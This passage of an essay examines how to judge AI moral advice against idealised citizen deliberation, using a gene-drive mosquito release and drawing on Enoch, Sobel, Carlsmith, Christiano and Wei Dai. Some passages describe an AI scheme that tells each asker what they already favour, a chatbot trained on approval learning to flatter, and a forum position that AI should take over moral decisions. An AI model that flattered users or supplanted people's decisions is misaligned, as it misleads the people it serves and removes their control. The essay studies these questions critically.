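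Some partial tests don't require the evaluator to know the right answer. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which researchers sent employers otherwise identical CVs under names that sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which candidates deserve an interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter. An evaluator could swap the two countries in the mosquito case, so that the judge's own country is the one downwind. If the scheme approved the release before the swap and condemned it afterwards, with every other fact unchanged, the evaluator would have found a bias. A scheme that passed could still be wrong in a way that treats both countries alike, for instance by giving too little weight to the children who die while either government waits.

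## Should AI be held to what people would conclude?

Suppose an evaluator somehow knew that 70% of ideal deliberations in the mosquito country would end in a trial. A developer whose AI scheme recommends refusal could still ask why that should count against the scheme. After all, none of those deliberations took place, and the citizens may want something else today. Philosophers have debated a similar question about what is good for a single person.

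### Why idealise at all?

Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because the person wants them. Most add that what counts is what the person would want if better informed. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies this addition. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it.

Enoch compares idealisation to charging a watch's battery. Charging it makes sense because there is a correct time, which a charged watch is more likely to show. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong and there would be no point in charging it. Similarly, informing people before asking what they want makes sense if their answer is evidence of what is good for them whether or not they want it. If their wanting something is what makes it good, Enoch sees no reason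 to improve their wants first. He accepts that informed wants give more believable results than actual ones, but thinks this is not enough to justify a theory, since many different theories could produce the same results.

The same choice arises for the mosquito standard. If ideal deliberators track the right answer about the mosquitoes as a well-kept watch tracks the time, something else, perhaps an AI system, might find that answer more reliably. If their conclusion is what makes an answer right, the evaluator has to explain why six weeks of deliberation can make an answer right when citizens' present opinions can't.

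Sobel answers that people can be wrong about what the thing they want is like. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage she imagines differs from the one she would get. Information makes her wants respond to the option as it really is. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers change the order of tasting and have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, but they don't need an opinion about which flavour should win. The test has to show the person accurately what each flavour tastes like, which is not a fact about value.

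Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start from a person's actual wants, because subjectivists want a person's good to be connected to the person as they are. Sobel finds this unconvincing, because visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good and do not feel threatened by the preferences they will form after hearing the answer.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch stood by his challenge. But he had already conceded that it has little force against theorists who openly propose to revise our idea of value instead of describing the one we have. Evaluators can claim the same exemption if they are proposing a standard for AI rather than explaining what "good" has always meant.

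Sobel's reply works well as a defence of informing people. A citizen who opposes gene-drive mosquitoes because she thinks a bite would alter her genes is opposing something nobody has proposed. The reply gives much less support to the other ideal conditions. Equal speaking rights and a majority vote don't help anyone understand what a release would be like, so they need a different defence, such as fairness. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides of the dispute have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. That seems right here too, since an evaluator could fully justify the briefing and still have no argument for the voting rule.

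### Too many ideal selves

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that anyone who had full information would be more like a god than a well-read human being. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns are probably not conscious, and galaxy Joe's best explanation of their appeal is that they are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but victims of successful brainwashing also agree with its results.

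A more ordinary example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too must decide whether his ideal self has read it. He would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. The mosquito assembly could face a similar problem with an accurate film about a dying child that turns most of its viewers into supporters of release. Whoever decides whether to show the film helps to determine the reference distribution, and no fact about mosquitoes settles that decision.

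Carlsmith finds problems with each way of identifying the right process of reflection. The facts alone do not determine how to balance simple principles against intuitions, or why people judge better when calm than when angry. People's present opinions about how to reflect conflict with each other, and relying on them would put those opinions beyond criticism. If following your favourite method meant giving up something you cherish, you might reasonably decide that the method was wrong. Asking which process your ideal self would choose is circular. Carlsmith says that "self-ratification is too cheap", because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well endorse the process that changed him.

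More checking doesn't help either. Suppose that what is valuable for Carlsmith is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years, with another ten copies approving each step. He could always ask for a hundred copies or a billion years, so he compares the exercise to a game of naming the largest number.

Carlsmith concludes that an ideal self has no authority over actual people unless they choose to give it some. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. He treats the various ideal selves as possible advisers, and thinks choosing among them is partly a matter of creating oneself.

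This argument is hard to answer if the standard is supposed to give one authoritative result, but it is weaker against a more modest use. Carlsmith points out that his possible selves may agree on a good deal even if they don't converge, and that hardly any of them would devote their resources to eating bricks. Similarly, the invented six-week and six-month assemblies differ over trial and refusal, but both end in release only 10% of the time. An evaluator could therefore fault a scheme that returned "release" in most of its runs without deciding which assembly was the better standard. But a scheme that returned "refusal" half the time would match only the longer assembly, so the evaluator would have to choose between them.

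One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that people start with small improvements they already trust, such as removing immediate dangers. After each improvement, the people it has helped would choose the next. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable. The commenter admits that even early steps involve value judgements and can change the balance of power within a group.

Carlsmith leaves the choice to the actual person. In the mosquito country, it would fall to the actual citizens or their representatives. Some circularity would remain, because a group that disagrees about which voting rule is best can't use the best one to settle the matter. But Carlsmith notes that people who are unsure which procedure is best may still all reject a terrible one. For example, citizens who disagree about how long an assembly should last might all refuse to let a company that sells the mosquitoes write the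 assembly's briefing.

### Shielding deliberation from competition

Actual people may not be free to choose well if they are trying to defeat each other. In a 2021 essay, Christiano distinguished deliberation, in which people learn, work out what they want and resolve disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people towards the beliefs that spread most easily and the AI systems that are available first. He expected competition to speed up as AI systems began to compete on people's behalf.

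He proposes to "decouple" the two, so that competition continues without affecting what people conclude. Pausing competition would be very difficult, because rivals would have to stop fighting and also stop any economic development that could later give one of them an advantage. Instead, they could leave the competing to AI systems that do what their owners intend and keep those owners safe. People could then deliberate at a comfortable pace, changing gradually over generations, even if technology allowed them to become much smarter at once. What humanity wants would not depend on which values are easiest to build into an AI system.

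This would bring real deliberation closer to Cohen's ideal, in which wealth and power do not affect the outcome. Christiano doubts the separation could be complete. People need to talk to others to think well, but any conversation can be used to manipulate them, which gives both sides a reason to become smarter faster than they would like. If they stay apart for safety, they can't learn from each other and may be enemies when they meet again.

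Another difficulty is that two groups might agree to treat each other well while they don't know which of them will be stronger, but may lose that opportunity once they find out. Similarly, the mosquito country and its neighbour could more easily agree on compensation before anyone knows which way the insects will drift.

Christiano also grants that competition can expose bad reasoning. A community that consistently makes mistakes about the world would normally fall behind others with more accurate views. If its resources were guaranteed, it might never notice its mistakes. Careful deliberators could get some of the same benefit by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition, then asking whether they still endorse those choices. Christiano would also keep some harmless rivalry, such as states competing to be good places to live.

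Wei Dai, who has long discussed these questions on LessWrong, thinks the danger is much greater. In the comments on Christiano's essay, he asks whether more than a few people know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. In his account, modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies were conquering others, avoiding conquest or trying to match richer rivals. He also thinks beliefs are partly social signals, like clothes, so standards of reasoning may drift as fashions do. New technology, such as social media, can also disrupt these standards unintentionally.

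Dai suggested that people could easily lose more than 50% of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that they would lose 10% through "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% through "hard" ones. He thought competition might cut the easy losses from 10% to about 5% but would prevent few of the hard ones. Among the easy failures, he worried most that people would permanently lock in a bad view, so he leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible.

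Neither estimate has much evidence to support it. Christiano saw little empirical support for the idea that permanent decline would be widespread. Dai answered that direct evidence about the far future is hard to find, and pointed to decline he could already see, such as personal attacks in local policy debates and people close to him who were certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen. We can't infer much about the next few centuries from a few bad years. But we can't take much reassurance from history either, because it contains no society that was fully protected from competition.

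If Dai is right, giving people more time and safety may not bring them closer to a good conclusion. An assembly deliberating about the mosquitoes would have some protection against drift, because new malaria figures could refute a bad theory, but it would have no similar evidence to correct its views on what it owes the neighbours.

### Handing the reflection to AI

If people deliberate so badly, should AI systems do it for them? A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion put this question to Dai and to MacAskill, the philosopher who doubts that most people would converge on the correct moral view. The participant described some possible positions and asked MacAskill which, if any, he held.

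- **AI help is dangerous, but a pause is unlikely.** Relying on AI for moral questions has a real chance of ending in catastrophe, because even AI systems that do what people intend may corrupt human values by accident. A sane world would pause AI development for decades. In this one, the best course is to make AI better at philosophy.
- **Human choice will be enough.** If AI systems do what people intend, the future will be close to the best possible if everyone gets a share of the universe's resources and can trade with others.
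- **AI should take over the decision.** If AI systems match the best human philosophers on familiar questions, they are no more likely than people to go wrong on unfamiliar ones. There is nothing special about the conclusions that human philosophers would reach.

The participant attributes the first position's fear of catastrophe to Dai, and agrees with him that the best plan would be a pause combined with efforts to enhance human intelligence. The participant then lists questions that might decide the dispute. Two of them are whether ordinary people with godlike powers would probably reshape the universe around more or less random values, and whether AI systems could carry out an idealised version of human reflection at least as well as people could. A perfect simulation of ideal human deliberation would be enough for the latter, though the participant does not think it is necessary.

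Current simulations are nowhere near perfect, since simulated Korean citizens ended on the wrong side of the nuclear question with every model tested. A more promising argument for handing decisions to AI is that it would only have to do better than the people who would otherwise decide. In a crisis, these may be political leaders with little time and poor judgement. This argument has some force when a decision can't wait, but very little in the mosquito case, where the government has six months and could hold an assembly.

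Matching people's conclusions on familiar questions also does not show that an AI could replace them on unfamiliar ones. People and AI systems may agree on familiar questions for different reasons, and then disagree when those reasons support different answers. The people would not necessarily be right in those cases.

Another problem, which Dai raises in the discussion, is that AI systems could give very different answers to different people. He wonders what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, tells Musk about philosophy. An evaluator could test for this by asking a scheme the mosquito question on behalf of a lakeside family, a highland farmer and a government minister. If the scheme recommended whatever each of them already favoured, the government would have no reason to treat any of its answers as the result of impartial reflection.

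Dai also thinks people are so bad at high-level strategy that strategic advice from AI might be worth more than help with philosophy, if people could verify the advice and leaders would listen. He points out that philosophy and strategy might advance much faster than science because they don't have to wait for experiments. But without experiments, mistakes may go unnoticed.

### When people would get it wrong

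Suppose 80% of ideal deliberations would end in refusal, but an AI scheme consistently recommends a trial because it accounts for something the citizens would miss. Penalising the scheme for being right would be perverse.

If the citizens would miss a fact, such as an effect of the drive on a related species, or an argument they could follow, the evaluator can add it to the briefing and see whether their conclusions change. If most assemblies then choose the trial, the original standard was at fault and the scheme has helped to correct it. If they understand the argument and still prefer to refuse the trial, it is less clear that they are mistaken, especially if the disagreement is about values.

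The hard case is an AI system that, like galaxy Joe, can't explain its reasons to anyone. Whether it could be right when ideal deliberators are wrong depends on what makes a moral conclusion right. In a reply to a commenter, Carlsmith compares three possibilities. If value doesn't depend on our attitudes but ideal reflection always leads us to it, ideal conclusions are reliable. If value also doesn't depend on our attitudes but ideal reflection doesn't always lead us to it, people may remain wrong however much they improve, although reflection was still their best chance of finding the truth. If ideal attitudes themselves make things valuable, they can't be mistaken. Carlsmith used to think this gave people a reason to trust ideal reflection whichever possibility was true. He has become more sceptical because he doubts that "ideal reflection" refers to a definite process.

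Reflection would also no longer be people's best chance of finding moral truth if an AI system were better at it. But people would have to know that it was better, and they can't tell a brilliant recommendation from a faulty one if they can't check either. The government could cautiously follow advice it doesn't understand when it can reverse the decision later. For a release, it would be safer to insist on reasons that citizens can understand. But if the AI is right about the release, children will die of malaria while people wait for those reasons.

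### Training towards the standard

If developers turn a benchmark into a training target, their scheme may learn only to imitate past conclusions, like the one tuned to return 70%, 20% and 10% on the mosquito question. That may be enough if the government only wants to forecast what its citizens would conclude about the mosquitoes, because then only the accuracy of the prediction matters. Imitation is more dangerous in an adviser. The scheme might repeat the citizens' verdict on mosquitoes when asked about a gene drive for rats, although rats carry different diseases and spread in different ways.

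Imitation could also contaminate the standard. Suppose a scheme learns from one deliberative poll that citizens prefer a trial, and millions of people then discuss gene drives with it. The next poll will draw its participants from those people. If they also prefer a trial, their agreement is weak evidence for the scheme's answer, because the scheme helped form the opinions that the evaluator is using to judge it. A mistake in the first poll's briefing might then survive for decades, as in the lock-in that Christiano fears, even if no one tried to deceive the public.

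Evaluators could reduce the problem by regularly holding new deliberations, with briefings written independently of the scheme, and by comparing people who have used the scheme with people who have not. That comparison will become harder as more people use the scheme.

Deliberative benchmarks may still be useful in training. Developers have to train chatbots towards something, and a chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them. Training it to imitate the conclusions of well-informed people could be an improvement.

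### A prediction is not consent

Even a perfect prediction of what the citizens would conclude is not a decision by the citizens. Enoch challenged the use of idealised wants in theories of value, but is more favourable to hypothetical agreement in some other settings. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) gives the example of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but she would if she were awake, so treating her seems permissible. In another example, someone is about to walk onto an unsafe bridge, and you can't warn them because you don't share a language. It may be permissible to hold them back despite their objections, because they would agree if they knew about the danger.

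Philosophers have two main reasons for doubting that hypothetical consent matters. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless someone uses it. A runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. The other is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the reasons people would have for consenting. If a patient would agree to treatment because she wants to go on living, that is already a good reason to treat her. If ideal citizens would choose a trial because it keeps the country's options open, the government could cite that reason without predicting what they would choose.

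Enoch replies by distinguishing two things people value in autonomy. Nonalienation is, roughly, the fit between what happens to someone and their own deep commitments. Sovereignty is making the decision oneself. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. For example, a doctor who knows that an unconscious patient would refuse blood on religious grounds has a reason to look for another treatment, even if the doctor thinks the religion is false. The patient's commitments matter because they are hers, so what she would have said is more than evidence of what is medically best.

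A reference distribution could play the same limited role for the mosquito country. It could show that a recommendation fits what the citizens care about, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But it could not give the government authority to act on the recommendation, because the citizens are conscious and the government can ask them.

The bridge example supports, at most, postponing the final decision and offering citizens six weeks to deliberate. It doesn't justify overruling citizens who vote for refusal, even if the government is confident that they would choose a trial after deliberating, because the case for holding someone back ends when an interpreter arrives and can explain the danger. If citizens deliberate and still vote for refusal, the government's prediction was wrong. They may also decline to deliberate, and the government can't make that choice for them by predicting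 what they would conclude.

A self-sustaining gene drive could shape the lives of people born long after the release, who can't be asked about it now. A careful estimate of what they would accept may be the closest anyone can come to their consent. Even this estimate is uncertain, because growing up without malaria, or without the mosquitoes, could change what they care about. But the citizens of neighbouring countries are alive now and have their own governments, so predicting that they would agree doesn't justify failing to ask them.
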